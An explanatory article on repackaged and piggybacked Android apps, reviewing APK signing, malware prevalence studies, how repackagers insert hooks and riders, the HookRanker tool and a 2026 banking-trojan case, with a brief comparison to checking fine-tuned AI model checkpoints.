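# Repackaged Android Apps, Similarity-Based Detection, and What They Suggest for Checking Model Checkpoints

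## What is a repackaged Android app?

A repackaged Android app is a copy of an app that someone other than the original developer has unpacked, usually altered, and signed again with a different key. Android lets people install apps from dozens of stores, or directly from a web page or email, so a copy can reach users without passing through the store where the developer published the original. Some copies differ from the original only in whose ads they show, while others hide malware in a game that still plays normally.

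Research on the subject goes back to 2011, when Desnos and Gueguen spoke at the Black Hat security conference in Abu Dhabi about taking Android apps apart and recovering readable code. Li, Bissyandé and Klein (2018), in *Rebooting Research on Detecting Repackaged Android Apps*, found 57 papers on the problem up to the end of 2017. The number of papers per year peaked in 2014 and then fell, although nobody had shown that the problem was solved. Much of this work compares a suspect app with other apps and looks for one that is too similar. The same idea could also be applied to AI models, which people download, alter and publish again.

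### Inside an APK

Android phones install apps from a file called APK. Google's *Application fundamentals* describes it as an archive of everything the app needs in order to run. Developers who publish through Google Play can upload a different format, the app bundle, but Google's servers then build APKs from it, and an APK is still what arrives on the phone. Technically it is an ordinary ZIP archive. Merlo, Ruggia and colleagues (2020), in *You Shall not Repackage! Demystifying Anti-Repackaging on Android*, pick out the parts that matter for repackaging:

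- `classes.dex` holds the compiled Java or Kotlin code, in a form known as DEX bytecode.
- `AndroidManifest.xml` describes the app's structure and lists the permissions it requests.
- `res/` holds resource files such as images.
- `lib/` holds any C or C++ code, compiled separately for each type of processor.
- `META-INF/` holds the developer's certificate and the app's signature.

An Android app has no single starting point. Its components are screens, background services, receivers that react to events such as a low battery, and providers that share data with other apps. The system can start each of them separately, but a screen or service can run only if the manifest declares it. Android also confines each app to a sandbox and gives it only the access it needs, so code that reads the user's contacts won't work unless the manifest requests that permission. Anyone who adds such code to an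 existing app must also add the permission request if the manifest doesn't already include it.

Editing all this takes little skill. DEX bytecode is much higher-level than machine instructions, and free tools convert it into smali, a notation that people can read and edit. Much of the smali can then be converted into Java. Apktool, a popular free program, decodes an app's resources to nearly their original form, lays the app out as a project folder, and rebuilds it after the user edits it. The rebuilt APK has no `META-INF` folder because the old signature no longer applies, so the user has to sign the new file before it will run.

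Developers can add checks to their code that crash the app if someone has tampered with it. An attacker must then find and disable the checks, rebuild the app, test it on a phone, and repeat until the copy works. Merlo and colleagues examined six published schemes for adding such checks and described ways around them, including a complete attack on the only one whose source code was public. They take the ready supply of working repackaged apps as a sign that attackers are winning. If they are right, protection depends mostly on recognising the copies afterwards.

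### What the signature shows

Android will not install an unsigned app. To sign an app, a developer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and puts the public key in a certificate inside the APK. The signing tool computes a hash of the file, a short digest that changes if the contents change, and signs the hash with the private key. At installation, the phone recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the public key.

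Signature checking has become stricter over time. The original scheme left some parts of the archive unprotected, such as ZIP metadata. According to the Android Open Source Project, the schemes supported since Android 7.0 hash the entire file except the block that holds the signature, so any change outside that block makes the signature invalid. An attacker also cannot strip out the newer signature and rely on the older one, because the older signature records that the newer one should be present, and the phone rejects the file if it is missing.

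A repackager therefore cannot keep the original signature but can easily replace it. Developers generate their own certificates without anyone's permission, and Android does not check whether an outside authority has vouched for them. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the holder of a certain key signed it, but it does not show that the key holder wrote the app or, on its own, who the key holder is.

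Google's *Sign your app* explains that when a phone receives an update, it compares the new version's signing certificate with the installed version's and accepts the update only if they match. This means only someone with the developer's private key can replace an installed app with an altered copy. But a repackager can give the copy a new package name, the identifier Android uses to tell apps apart, and it will install as a separate app. The check also gives no protection on a phone that has never had the original, because there is no earlier certificate to compare.

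Google is now linking app signing keys to verified developer identities. Since 30 September 2026, users in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand can install apps from seven participating stores only if a verified developer has registered them (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The global rollout starts in January 2027 (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Users can still install an unverified app from elsewhere after changing a setting, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours.

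Registration ties a package name and the fingerprint of a signing certificate to a verified person or organisation. If several developers use the same package name, Google's *Register on Android Developer Console* gives priority to the developer whose keys account for more than half of all known installs, which should normally favour the original developer of a popular app. If nobody has a majority, any developer with at least 50 installs may register the name. The repackager of an obscure app could therefore qualify, and any repackager willing to show identification can register a new name instead. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares verification to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review the app. This should hinder repeat offenders, but finding out whether one app is a copy of another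 still requires comparing the two.

### Repackaging, cloning, piggybacking

Papers in this field use half a dozen overlapping terms, which Li and colleagues try to distinguish. *Repackaging* is the process of unpacking an app, probably modifying it, and packaging it again. An original and its repackaged version form a *repackaging pair*. *Cloning* is broader because it also includes rebuilding a program from its documentation or from the experience of using it, without using the original file. On Android the distinction hardly matters in practice, because repackaging is the easiest way to clone an app. *Reuse* is a neutral term for building on existing code, whether a few methods or whole functions. *Plagiarism* implies that someone has wrongfully taken another developer's work.

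The remaining two terms concern malware. *Piggybacking* means repackaging a harmless app to include a malicious payload. Many repackaged apps carry no such payload. *Camouflage* is a form of piggybacking in which the malware author keeps the look of a well-known app but changes the code behind it, sometimes replacing the main function entirely.

To build a dataset, Li and colleagues used a measurable rule: two apps are a repackaging pair if they share at least 80% of their code and different developers signed them. Even an otherwise unchanged copy qualifies, because the new signature gives the file a different checksum. The rule is practical but doesn't fully match the definitions. A camouflaged app with the original's screens and mostly new code may fall well below 80%. Two unrelated apps can also pass the threshold if most of their code comes from the same advertising kit or another *common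 library*, meaning third-party code that many apps include. A similarity score is therefore evidence of repackaging, but the strength of that evidence depends on which code is compared.

In *Understanding Android App Piggybacking*, Li, Li and colleagues name three parts of a piggybacked app. The *carrier* is the original app, the *rider* is the malicious code added to it, and the *hook* is the point where control passes from carrier to rider. Suppose someone takes a torch app and adds code that sends text messages to a premium-rate number. The torch app is the carrier and the messaging code is the rider. The hook might be one extra line in the routine that runs when the torch app opens. Without that line, the messaging code would never run. The user sees a working torch and later gets an unexpectedly high phone bill.

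This distinction also explains why detecting copies is a different task from detecting malware. Comparing two apps mostly measures how much of the carrier they share, but the harmful code is in the rider, which the original app does not contain.

### Why people do it

Many free apps earn money from advertisements, and one motive for repackaging them is to redirect that income. Another is piracy, since a cracked copy of a paid app can circulate for free. Ustwo Games, the developer of the puzzle game *Monument Valley*, reported that users had paid for only 5% of its installations on Android. The literature review by Li and colleagues cites this figure and also mentions the many copies on sale under other authors' names. The figure covers all unpaid installations, so it does not show how many involved an altered app. A rival might also release a deliberately unstable copy to damage the original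 developer's reputation.

Some people repackage apps for benign reasons, or at least without intending to harm the user. Apktool's description includes translating apps, adding features and supporting other platforms. The original developer may still not welcome the result.

Attackers repackage popular apps because these apps already have an audience, and because users have little reason to suspect a copy that works as expected. This helps explain why so much early Android malware came in repackaged apps. The harm can go beyond nuisance charges. Jung and colleagues showed that repackaged versions of Korean banking apps could redirect money transfers without the attacker obtaining the victim's account details.

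### Scoring a detector

Three numbers come up whenever researchers report how well a detector works. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the detector catches. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are right. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a store has 1,000 apps, of which 50 are repackaged. A detector flags 60 apps, 40 of them correctly. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 60, or about 67%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so it is hard to get a high F1 by maximizing only one. A detector that flagged all 1,000 apps would have perfect recall but 5% precision. The ordinary average of those is about 0.53, while F1 is under 0.10.

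Precision also depends on how common the copies are. If the same store held only 5 repackaged apps, and the detector caught the same share of them and wrongly flagged the same share of legitimate apps, it would find 4 copies and raise about 21 false alarms. Its precision would drop to 16%. Researchers often test on collections with many copies, so a detector that had high precision in their tests may have lower precision in a real store.

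### The same problem with model files

As with APKs, people publish altered copies of AI models, and anyone who downloads one has to decide whether it is what its publisher says it is. A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, often billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and a *checkpoint* is a saved file of those weights. A *base model* is one that a developer releases for others to build on. Anyone with the file can train it further, perhaps on legal documents or in another language, and publish the result as a *fine-tune*. The publisher will typically name the base model and describe the extra training, but someone who downloads the checkpoint sees only numbers, with no equivalent of smali to read. They would like to know whether the checkpoint really comes from the base model it names, and whether anyone has added behaviour that the description leaves out.

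## How much Android malware is repackaged?

Comparing apps can only catch malware that is a copy of another app, so its value as a defence depends on how common such copies are. In the first large collection of Android malware, most samples were repackaged apps. In a much bigger collection published five years later, the share was far smaller, although researchers disagree about which samples to count as repackaged.

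### The 86% figure

The best-known figure comes from *Dissecting Android Malware* (2012), in which Zhou and Jiang examined 1,260 malware samples that had appeared between August 2010 and October 2011. Here, a *sample* is a distinct file, and a *family* is a group of samples that security companies treat as the same malware and give one name. The collection covered 49 of the roughly 52 families that security companies and researchers had reported by then.

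Zhou and Jiang classified 1,083 of their 1,260 malware samples, or 86.0%, as repackaged. The other 177 were standalone apps, which the malware authors had written entirely themselves. Zhou and Jiang checked for repackaging by hand. If a sample had the same package name as a free app in Google's official store, they downloaded the official app and compared the two. The differences were typically the malicious payload. If they couldn't get an original, they disassembled the sample and judged whether the malicious code was a natural part of what the app did. If it wasn't, they counted the sample as repackaged.

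The apps repackaged to carry malware included paid apps, games, utilities and pornographic apps. One malware family, BgServ, was hidden in a repackaged copy of a security tool that Google had released to remove another family, DroidDream, from infected phones.

The first half of the test gives good evidence of copying because the analyst has both files. The second half gives weaker evidence, because malicious code unrelated to an app's purpose may come from a repackager or from the original developer, who perhaps included an advertising kit without knowing what it did. An analyst with only one file can't easily tell these cases apart.

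The figure also depends heavily on two families. Variants of DroidKungFu made up 37.5% of the samples and AnserverBot another 14.8%, together just over half, while 16 of the 49 families had only one sample each. Without those two families, at least 423 of the remaining 600 samples, about 70%, were still repackaged. The share is much lower when counted by family, since only 25 of the 49 used repackaging, while 25 used standalone apps (GoldDream used both).

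### Why samples and families give different answers

Once a malware author has written a payload and worked out how to insert it, adding it to another app takes very little work. Each modified app is a new file and counts as a new sample. Suppose one group puts its payload into 900 different games, while nine other groups each write a malicious app from scratch and release ten versions of it. Of the 990 samples, 91% are repackaged, but only one of the ten malware families uses repackaging.

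A store that scans every upload needs the share of samples that are repackaged, because it has to deal with individual files. The share of families is more useful for estimating how many malware authors rely on repackaging, although a family doesn't always correspond to one author. Neither share accounts for the number of installs, which may range from none for one sample to a million for another.

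Families can also be too coarse, because samples in the same family sometimes behave quite differently. Some researchers therefore divide families into *varieties*, groups of samples that carry the same version of the payload.

### The reversal by 2017

Wei, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Ground Truth Analysis of Current Android Malware*, used all three units. Their collection contained 24,650 samples that researchers and security companies had discovered between 2010 and 2016. They sorted these into 71 families and 135 varieties, then analysed up to three samples of each variety by hand, 405 in all. Repackaging was much rarer than in the earlier collection, but the size of the drop depends on the unit:

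| Share that is repackaged | Zhou and Jiang, 2010–2011 | Wei and colleagues, 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,083 of 1,260 (86%) | 1,833 of 24,650 (7%) |
| Varieties | no count | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| Families | 25 of 49 (51%) | 24 of 71 (34%) |

The repackaged share fell by more than 90% when measured by samples and by about a third when measured by families. Even the family counts are not perfectly comparable, because Zhou and Jiang listed six DroidKungFu variants as separate families, while Wei and colleagues treated DroidKungFu as one family with six varieties.

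What replaced repackaging also depends on whether varieties or samples are counted. Standalone apps made up 63% of varieties but 35% of samples. In another 7% of varieties, which contained 58% of all samples, the malicious code was in a library inside an otherwise legitimate app. Most adware reaches phones this way, when a developer adds an advertising kit to earn money, possibly without realising that it also collects personal data or pushes unwanted ads. One such kit, Airpush, supplied 7,843 samples, almost a third of the collection, but counts as only one family and one variety.

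Wei and colleagues concluded that repackaging was no longer the dominant way to build Android malware. Their figures support this even with the adware library cases left out, since repackaged apps were only about 18% of the remaining samples. But the gap between Zhou and Jiang's 86% and Wei and colleagues' 7% is partly due to different definitions. Zhou and Jiang had no separate category for libraries, and a library that spies on users doesn't naturally belong in a game, so it could have counted as repackaging under the second half of their test. If every library case counted that way, the later figure would be 65%.

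The measured share of repackaged malware also depends on how researchers select their samples. Wei and colleagues ran about 1.46 million apps through 55 antivirus products, and about 248,000 were flagged by at least one. They kept the 52,520 apps that at least half of the products flagged, then removed those without a clear family name, which left about a tenth of the 248,000. This strict rule makes it likely that the samples are malware, but it favours well-known families that security companies agree on. If obscure repackaged apps are harder to recognise, the 7% figure is too low.

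The share of malware varieties that used repackaging rose until 2012, after which standalone malware became dominant. Wei and colleagues suggest that better defences against repackaging had made it less attractive, and that malware writers had become skilled enough to build convincing apps of their own. The first explanation is doubtful if it refers to protections inside apps, since Merlo and colleagues later found ways around all six of the published schemes they examined. There is better evidence for the second. Among the families that Wei and colleagues classed as standalone, FakeAV posed as a professional-looking antivirus program and Bankun looked exactly like a real Korean banking app. A detector that looks for copied code could miss an app like Bankun, because its developers could imitate the bank's screens without reusing the bank's code.

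### How riders changed

In *Eight Years of Rider Measurement in the Android Malware Ecosystem*, another study from the same period, Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini (2018) reached almost the opposite conclusion about standalone malware. They analysed 1,282,022 malicious apps in 1,201 families, dating from 2010 to 2017, mainly to find out what the riders did. The apps came from AndroZoo, a research collection of apps from Google Play and other sources.

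With over a million samples, the researchers couldn't compare each app with its original, so they compared members of the same family with each other. If a malware author adds one rider to many different apps, the apps will vary but the rider will stay much the same. The researchers broke each app into methods, the routines that make up a program, and recorded each method's structure, so renaming a method would not affect the comparison. They counted a method as part of the rider if it appeared in at least 90% of a family's samples. They chose 90% instead of 100% because antivirus products sometimes put a sample in the wrong family.

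They then checked which Android functions the riders called in each quarter, and found large changes:

- **Text messages.** In 2013 about 40% of families could send text messages, usually to run up charges on premium-rate numbers. By late 2016 only about 10% could.
- **Internet connections.** More riders came to use functions for connecting to web servers. Malware can use such a connection to send out personal data or to download a new payload.
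- **Native code.** The share of families that loaded code written in languages such as C rose to 80% in 2017. The paper gives the 2011 share as 25% in one place and 15% in another, but the increase is large either way.
- **Encryption.** All families used encryption functions in 2011. The share fell to 60% the following year and then climbed to 90% by 2017.
- **Loading code at runtime.** By 2017 about 70% of families could load additional DEX bytecode while the app was running.

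Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini think the first Android malware authors were technically skilled, less skilled ones then joined them, and malware later had to be concealed to avoid detection. This would explain the dip in encryption, but the function calls alone can't confirm it, because ordinary apps also encrypt data and load native code, and ransomware needs encryption to lock the victim's files.

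The changes still make malware harder to analyse. Malware that sends premium-rate text messages must call a recognisable Android function, which an analyst can find in the DEX bytecode. If the rider only downloads and runs another file, the APK may not contain the harmful part. Zhou and Jiang had already found four families that fetched or unpacked their payloads after installation, but these accounted for only 85 of their samples.

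### Who added the library?

Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini estimate that only 1.36% to 13% of Android malware samples are standalone. The lower figure covers families with fewer than seven samples, because they assumed that standalone malware comes in small families, and a few families whose members were nearly identical. The higher figure also includes about 200,000 samples that had no family name. They stress that the estimate applies only to their collection. Both figures are far below the 35% that Wei and colleagues reported.

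They question the 35% because Wei and colleagues had examined only about 405 samples by hand, and because some of the supposedly standalone families were very large. They think it unlikely, for instance, that the Lotoor family's roughly 1,900 samples were all standalone. But Wei and colleagues describe Lotoor as a generic name for a range of hacking tools, which they divided into 15 varieties, so the family could easily be large without any repackaging.

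Much of the disagreement is over adware. The largest families in Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini's collection were Dowgin, with about 260,000 samples, and Kuguo and Airpush, with about 100,000 each. Together they make up over a third of the collection. Wei and colleagues treated all three as libraries that app developers had probably included themselves, while Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini treated the shared code as a rider. Their technique can't distinguish an advertising kit that thousands of developers have included from a payload that one person has inserted into thousands of apps, because in both cases the same methods appear in apps that otherwise have little in common.

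An analyst could confirm that a third party added suspicious code to a particular app by finding an earlier version without that code, signed by a different developer. Neither study did this across its whole collection, so the share of samples that contain malicious code alongside a legitimate app is much better established than the share in which a third party added that code.

### Malware on Google Play

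Google Play is a special case because Google checks apps before publishing them. Cao, Ahmed and Rubin (2022), in *Rotten Apples Spoil the Bunch*, studied malware that had passed those checks between January 2016 and July 2021. They read 6,112 blog posts from 19 security companies and tracked down 1,238 of the malicious apps described in them, from 134 families. They then analysed one app from each of 105 families by hand. Most of the other 29 families were too heavily obfuscated or encrypted to analyse.

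Cao and colleagues state that their dataset contains no repackaged apps. Of the 105 apps analysed, 65 had substantial harmless features of their own, such as a weather forecast or a video player, which made them look legitimate. The researchers call these "unique apps" and contrast them with repackaged ones. Other apps relied on imitation. For example, one changed its name and icon after installation to resemble Google Maps. When the user tapped the icon, it opened the real Google Maps while showing full-screen ads in the background.

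This fits the shift towards standalone malware, but it doesn't show that repackaging had disappeared. Cao and colleagues describe repackaged apps as ones that resemble harmless apps in the store, and they don't report a systematic search for originals elsewhere. They also studied only one app per family, so they could have missed repackaged members of a mixed family like GoldDream. Google Play may also be an unusually poor place to publish a copy, because Google already holds many of the originals. The result is weak evidence about other stores, or about apps that people install directly from a web page.

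### How many apps in a store are repackaged?

The share of malware that is repackaged can be very different from the share of all apps that are repackaged. A hypothetical store has 100,000 apps, of which 1,300 are repackaged and 100 are malicious. If 86 of the malicious apps are repackaged, then 86% of the malware is repackaged but only 1.3% of all apps are.

*Repackaged Smartphone Applications* (2013), by Jiang's doctoral student Wu Zhou, reports two measurements of the share of all apps that are repackaged. For the first, Zhou used DroidMOSS, which compares fingerprints of apps' code, on samples from six third-party markets. Depending on the market, 5% to 13% of the apps were repackaged, mostly to replace the original ads or add new ones. DroidMOSS had to compare apps pair by pair, which limited it to small samples. In a sample of 200 apps, 5% is ten apps, so a few mistakes could change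 the result noticeably.

The second system, PiggyApp, compares only the main part of each app and uses a faster search, which let Wu Zhou check all 84,767 apps collected from seven markets in the first week of March 2011. PiggyApp identified 1,094 copies with added code, or 1.3% of the total. The rate was 1.0% in Google's official market and ranged from 0.97% in one American market to 2.7% in one Chinese market. Zhou calls all these copies piggybacked, although all but 26 contained added advertising code and no known malicious payload.

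PiggyApp's rates are lower partly because it looks for a narrower kind of copy. A cracked game with no added code would count as repackaged for DroidMOSS but not for PiggyApp, which looks for copies with extra modules. PiggyApp also needs the original for comparison, and the collection contained no paid apps, which are obvious targets for piracy. Its known errors were fairly small by comparison. PiggyApp found 73 of 77 copies the researchers already knew about, and in a trial on 4,000 random apps, 39 of the 41 pairs it flagged were correct. The 1.3% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, even for copies with added code.

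Many of the copies should have been easy for Google to find. Of the 683 in the official market, 513 were based on apps also there. The other 170 were based on apps from third-party markets, perhaps because the repackagers wanted to reach the official market's larger audience. A store that checks uploads only against its own catalogue would miss copies like these.

### The current share is unknown

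Nobody appears to have published a new measurement of either share in 2025 or 2026. The 86% describes malware from 2010 and 2011, and the 7% describes a collection that ends in 2016, so neither is a reliable estimate for today. *Scaling Up* (2025), a paper on classifying malware, mentions reports that about 25% of the content on Google Play is repackaged, but it cites an earlier source. That figure is about 25 times what PiggyApp found in the official market in 2011.

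Newer collections show that malware has changed. *AndroTruth* (2025) describes a dataset based on security companies' technical reports, in which malware that targets bank accounts or private data makes up nearly 70% of the samples. These categories describe what the malware does, so they can't be used to count repackaged apps. A banking trojan could be a repackaged app or a new app made to look like a bank's. A few families still dominate. The ten largest supply 52% of the samples, and one banking family, Godfather, supplies 14%, so any new count of repackaging by sample would depend heavily on how the makers of a few families work.

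Repackaging certainly still happens. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) examined 8,421 samples of stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring another person's phone, and found evidence of repackaging among them, but the samples date from no later than December 2022. Other recent reports count infected devices instead of files. In November 2026, *Preinstalled Keenadu malware turns up on 220,000+ Android devices* (Markovic, 2026) reported on malware that was already on phones when people bought them. Device counts indicate harm better than sample counts do, but preinstalled malware does not need a popular app to persuade people to install it.

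Old samples still affect research, although malware has changed since they were collected. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware* (2025) tested how well antivirus products recognise altered apps. Before duplicates were removed, its 12,807 malware samples included 1,235 from Zhou and Jiang's collection and 5,555 from Drebin, which extends that collection to 2012. Together, these made up more than half of the malware. A detector that does well on such a mixture may get much of its score from the kind of repackaged malware that was common in 2011.

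## What do repackagers change in the original app?

A researcher needs both the copy and the original to find out what a repackager changed. Li and colleagues collected 950 such pairs for their 2017 study, *Understanding Android App Piggybacking*. Li's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Boosting Static Security Analysis of Android Apps through Code Instrumentation*, covers the same work and gives many of the figures. Most of the copies added files, permissions and screens, but they often changed very little of the original code.

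### From 543,002 pairs to 950

Li and colleagues started with the AndroZoo collection and sent each app to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. They counted an app as malicious if at least one product flagged it. They then looked for pairs of apps with the same package name, one malicious and one harmless, and found 543,002. They kept only pairs in which the harmless app was older.

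Many of these pairs came from a single developer, who had perhaps added an advertising kit to a later version. Removing pairs with the same signing certificate left 71,206. The researchers also required both apps to have the same version number and to need the same version of Android, on the assumption that most repackagers don't bother to change these. That left 1,497 candidates. They then compared the code and dropped pairs that were less than 80% similar or whose copy had no new code. This left the 950 pairs they studied.

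These filters make it likely that each pair is genuine, but they also exclude many other copies. They leave out repackagers who change the package name so that the copy can sit beside the original on a phone, and those who alter only images or text. The sample is also skewed. Li reports that 78% of the originals were games and that 71% of the copies came from Anzhi, a Chinese app market, against 2.2% from Google Play. Half of the copies appeared within 33 days of the original.

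### New files, permissions and screens

The table shows how many of the 950 copies had each kind of change, according to Li:

| Change from the original | Share of copies |
|---|---|
| Added resource files | 91% |
| Added screens | 88% |
| Added permission requests | 85% |
| Added receivers for system events | 75% |
| Added background services | 74% |
| Removed or renamed resource files | 38% |
| Added native code files | 10% |
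| Added DEX files | 8% |
| Replaced the screen that opens first | 8% |

Only 6% of the copies left the resource files unchanged. Most of the added files were images, sound or video, and relatively few copies had extra code outside the main code file. Some files that seemed to be missing had only been renamed. In one pair, the code was 99.9% similar but the resources were only 72.3% similar, partly because six images had slightly different names. Li suspects that repackagers rename files to defeat comparisons based on resources, but rebuilding tools may explain some cases. For example, Li lists a folder name that changed from `drawable-480dpi` to `drawable-xxhdpi`. Both names refer to the same screen density, so a tool could have made the change automatically.

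The copies also requested permissions that the originals didn't. One of them, `SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW`, which lets an app draw on top of other apps, appeared in 458 of the copies but only 26 of the originals. About 80% of the copies requested permissions that their code didn't need, although legitimate developers often do this too.

In 590 copies, the manifest requested the same permission twice, usually because the repackager had added a request that the original already contained. Someone editing the file by hand would probably notice the duplicate, but a script that pastes in a fixed block of text would not, so Li thinks repackagers had largely automated the work. *Ungrafting Malicious Code from Piggybacked Android Apps* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report on a slightly larger version of the dataset, found duplicate requests in 60% of the copies and 9% of the originals. Duplicate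 requests are therefore a useful warning sign of repackaging, but not proof.

Li checked a random sample of the new screens by hand and found that they mostly showed advertisements, from kits that the repackagers had added to collect the revenue themselves. Since a single antivirus alarm was enough to label an app as malicious, many of the 950 copies may be closer to PiggyApp's ad-carrying copies than to spyware or banking trojans.

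### Getting the payload to run

Wei and colleagues distinguish two ways to make an added payload run. In *isolated repackaging*, the payload has its own trigger and no connection to the original app's functions. In *integrated repackaging*, the malware author changes how the original app runs so that the payload runs with it. Of the 24 families in their collection that used repackaging, nine used only isolated repackaging, twelve used only integrated repackaging, and three used both.

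Kemoge, a family that installs further malware, is one of the isolated cases. The repackager can start such a payload by adding a receiver for an event such as the phone connecting to a network. The payload then runs even if the user isn't playing the game it came with.

VikingHorde, another family of the same general type, uses integrated repackaging. It replaces the app's first screen with its own, which starts the malware's monitoring service and then opens the original, so the user still gets the expected app. Li found 73 copies with a replaced first screen, including one of a labyrinth game.

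A simpler way to integrate a payload is to insert a call to it in the original code. Li, Li and colleagues (2017) examined 500 of the pairs in *On Locating Malicious Code in Piggybacked Android Apps*, counting both inserted calls and added components that start independently. Of the copies, 54% had exactly one inserted call and 32% had none. Added components that could start the payload were more common, appearing in 428 of the 500 copies. Since every copy had either an inserted call or an added component, 269 must have had both.

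In one app built with the Unity game engine, the repackager used both kinds together. The repackager inserted a single line near the start of the routine that runs when the app opens, to call the rider. The repackager also added a receiver that responds when the user installs another app, the network connection changes, or the phone finishes starting up, so the rider can still start even if the user never opens the app again.

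Receivers made up 1,353 of the 1,691 added components that served as hooks. They are convenient because a repackager can add them without understanding the original code. Adding several gives the payload more chances to run. The most common number of component hooks in a copy was three.

Inserted calls take more care, but repackagers can save effort by putting them in a common library. In 65 of the 500 copies, the call was in Unity's code. Many games contain the same Unity code, so a repackager who has worked out where to insert the call in one game can reuse the edit in others. Li and colleagues found that hooks were generally in library code rather than code the app's developer wrote. Detectors that ignore libraries to avoid matching unrelated apps may therefore also ignore the one line that starts the payload.

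### Small edits, large riders

Repackagers reuse payloads as well as hooks. Li and colleagues counted 504,838 added methods across 1,031 copies, and 39% of them appeared in identical form in more than one copy. More than 100 copies shared the same 124 methods. In the later set of 500, the receiver `com.fivefeiwo.coverscreen.SR` appeared in 50 different apps.

Li found 71 copies signed with a certificate stored under the name RANGFEI. Their riders, the code added in repackaging, fell into eight groups. The antivirus labels for the groups had little in common, so whoever held the key seems to have been inserting several different payloads. Some rider code had circulated for years. Li and colleagues found packages from the riders they studied in 252 of Zhou and Jiang's malware samples from 2010 and 2011. Some of this shared code may have been ordinary advertising kits, since the researchers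 counted all added code as part of the rider.

The added code can be much larger than the edit that connects it. The 1,031 copies gained an average of about 490 methods each. In 610 of the 1,497 candidate pairs, the copy contained all of the original code unchanged. Where repackagers had changed the original code, they changed a median of one method.

Li and colleagues report that the rider can even be much larger than the carrier. Such pairs can still meet the requirement that the two apps be at least 80% similar because of how similarity was measured. The researchers calculated the share of the original's methods that survived unchanged in the copy and the share of the copy's methods that came unchanged from the original, then used whichever was higher. Suppose an original app has 5,000 methods, and a repackager alters one and adds 20,000. Only about 20% of the copy's methods come unchanged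 from the original, but 4,999 of the original's 5,000 methods survive, so the pair scores 99.98%, the same as if the repackager had added only ten methods.

Repackaging doesn't always make an app's code file larger. RePack is a benchmark of 15,297 repackaging pairs that accompanied the 2018 literature review by Li, Bissyandé and Klein. The code file was larger in over 70% of its copies and smaller in nearly 30%. RePack includes repackaged apps in general, whereas the piggybacking study kept only copies with new code. A repackager might shrink the file by removing the original's advertising kit, for instance. A smaller file can still contain a new payload if the repackager removed more than they added. A store that looked only for larger copies would miss a substantial minority of repackaged apps.

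### Finding the payload without the original

Analysts often have only the copy, so Li and colleagues built HookRanker, a tool that ranks the parts of an app by how likely they are to be the entry point to a rider. Java code is divided into *packages*, groups of related code that are separate from the package name identifying the whole app. HookRanker counts how often the code in each package calls code in the others, and then calculates four values for each package:

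- the number of calls it receives from other packages;
- the number of other packages that call it;
- the number of steps to the most distant package it can reach, by the shortest route;
- the total number of calls in the part of the app it can reach.

A rider's entry point should score low on the first two, because repackagers usually connect it with very few calls. It should score high on the last two, because the harmful code tends to be several calls away from the hook and the rider may be large. If $v_i(p)$ is the $i$-th value for package $p$, and each sum in a denominator runs over all packages $q$ in the app, the score is

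$$s_p = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(1-\frac{v_i(p)}{\sum_q v_i(q)}\right)+\sum_{i=3}^{4}\frac{v_i(p)}{\sum_q v_i(q)}$$

All four values have equal weight. The tool also discards candidates that look too closely connected to the rest of the app, such as packages that call each other in a loop, since a developer probably wrote those to work together.

Added components need a different ranking because the original code may never call them. HookRanker gives a component a higher score if it responds to many events, especially events that piggybacked apps commonly use. The researchers set the event weights using piggybacked apps they had already studied. If the test apps were among them, the results for components may somewhat overstate HookRanker's accuracy.

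Li and colleagues tested the tool on the 341 copies that had at least one inserted call. In 285 of them, the five highest-ranked packages included every package that such a call led to, for a headline accuracy of 83.6%. In 305 copies, or 89.4%, they included at least one. For added components, the top five included all the hooks in 82.2% of the relevant copies and at least one in 99.5%.

These figures don't measure how well HookRanker detects malware, because every app in the test was already known to be piggybacked. The tool will also produce a ranking for a harmless app. Even when it succeeds on a copy with one inserted call, up to four of the five packages it lists are false leads. The list still helps an analyst who would otherwise have to search the whole app. In the earlier report, the top-ranked package was correct 68.4% of the time.

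The choice of test apps probably raised the measured accuracy too. *Automatically locating malicious packages in piggybacked Android apps* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017) says the test used 500 pairs because the tool failed to rank possible hooks in some of the others. The longer paper on HookRanker says instead that some pairs were left out because comparing the repackaged app with the original didn't clearly show where the hooks were. Either way, accuracy over the full dataset could be lower.

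### One line in a banking app

Most of these copies date from 2016 or earlier, but a recent case follows the same pattern. On 14 October 2026, the mobile security company ThreatFabric published *Hirudo*, a report on an Android trojan that steals banking credentials and lets criminals control a victim's phone remotely. Hirudo arrives through working shopping, video or drama apps, which show a fake update message and install the trojan as a second app. The trojan can then replace a real banking app with an altered copy.

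Hirudo recognises 42 financial apps but has replacement copies for only eight, all Indonesian apps from seven banks. Each copy keeps the original's package name and version number, so it would have passed the filters that Li and colleagues used to find candidate pairs. The criminals signed the copies with a test key publicly available to Android developers, so Android refuses to install one as an update to the real app. Hirudo therefore uninstalls the real app first, again disguising the process as an update. The victim can still interrupt the removal or the installation.

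ThreatFabric analyzed one of the altered banking apps and found the bank's code almost unchanged. The criminals had inserted a single line, which starts components they had added to the app. Those components disable the app's security checks, including the ones that look for a false signature or for software reading the screen. The customer still sees the bank's real screens, but someone else may be controlling the phone.

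This edit is small by most measures. Translating the app into another language would change far more of its files and might do no harm. The number of changed lines also can't distinguish Hirudo from some of the adware in the older dataset. In seven of the Unity apps that Li and colleagues examined, the inserted call led to a package called `com.google.ads`, the name of Google's advertising kit. If the name was genuine, the hook only showed ads, whereas a hook of about the same size in the banking app switched off the app's defences. Names are weak evidence, though, because malware authors also borrow them. DroidKungFu, for example, hid its payload in `com.google.update`. To tell such cases apart, an analyst has to follow the inserted line and examine the code it starts.

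## How is the code of two apps compared?

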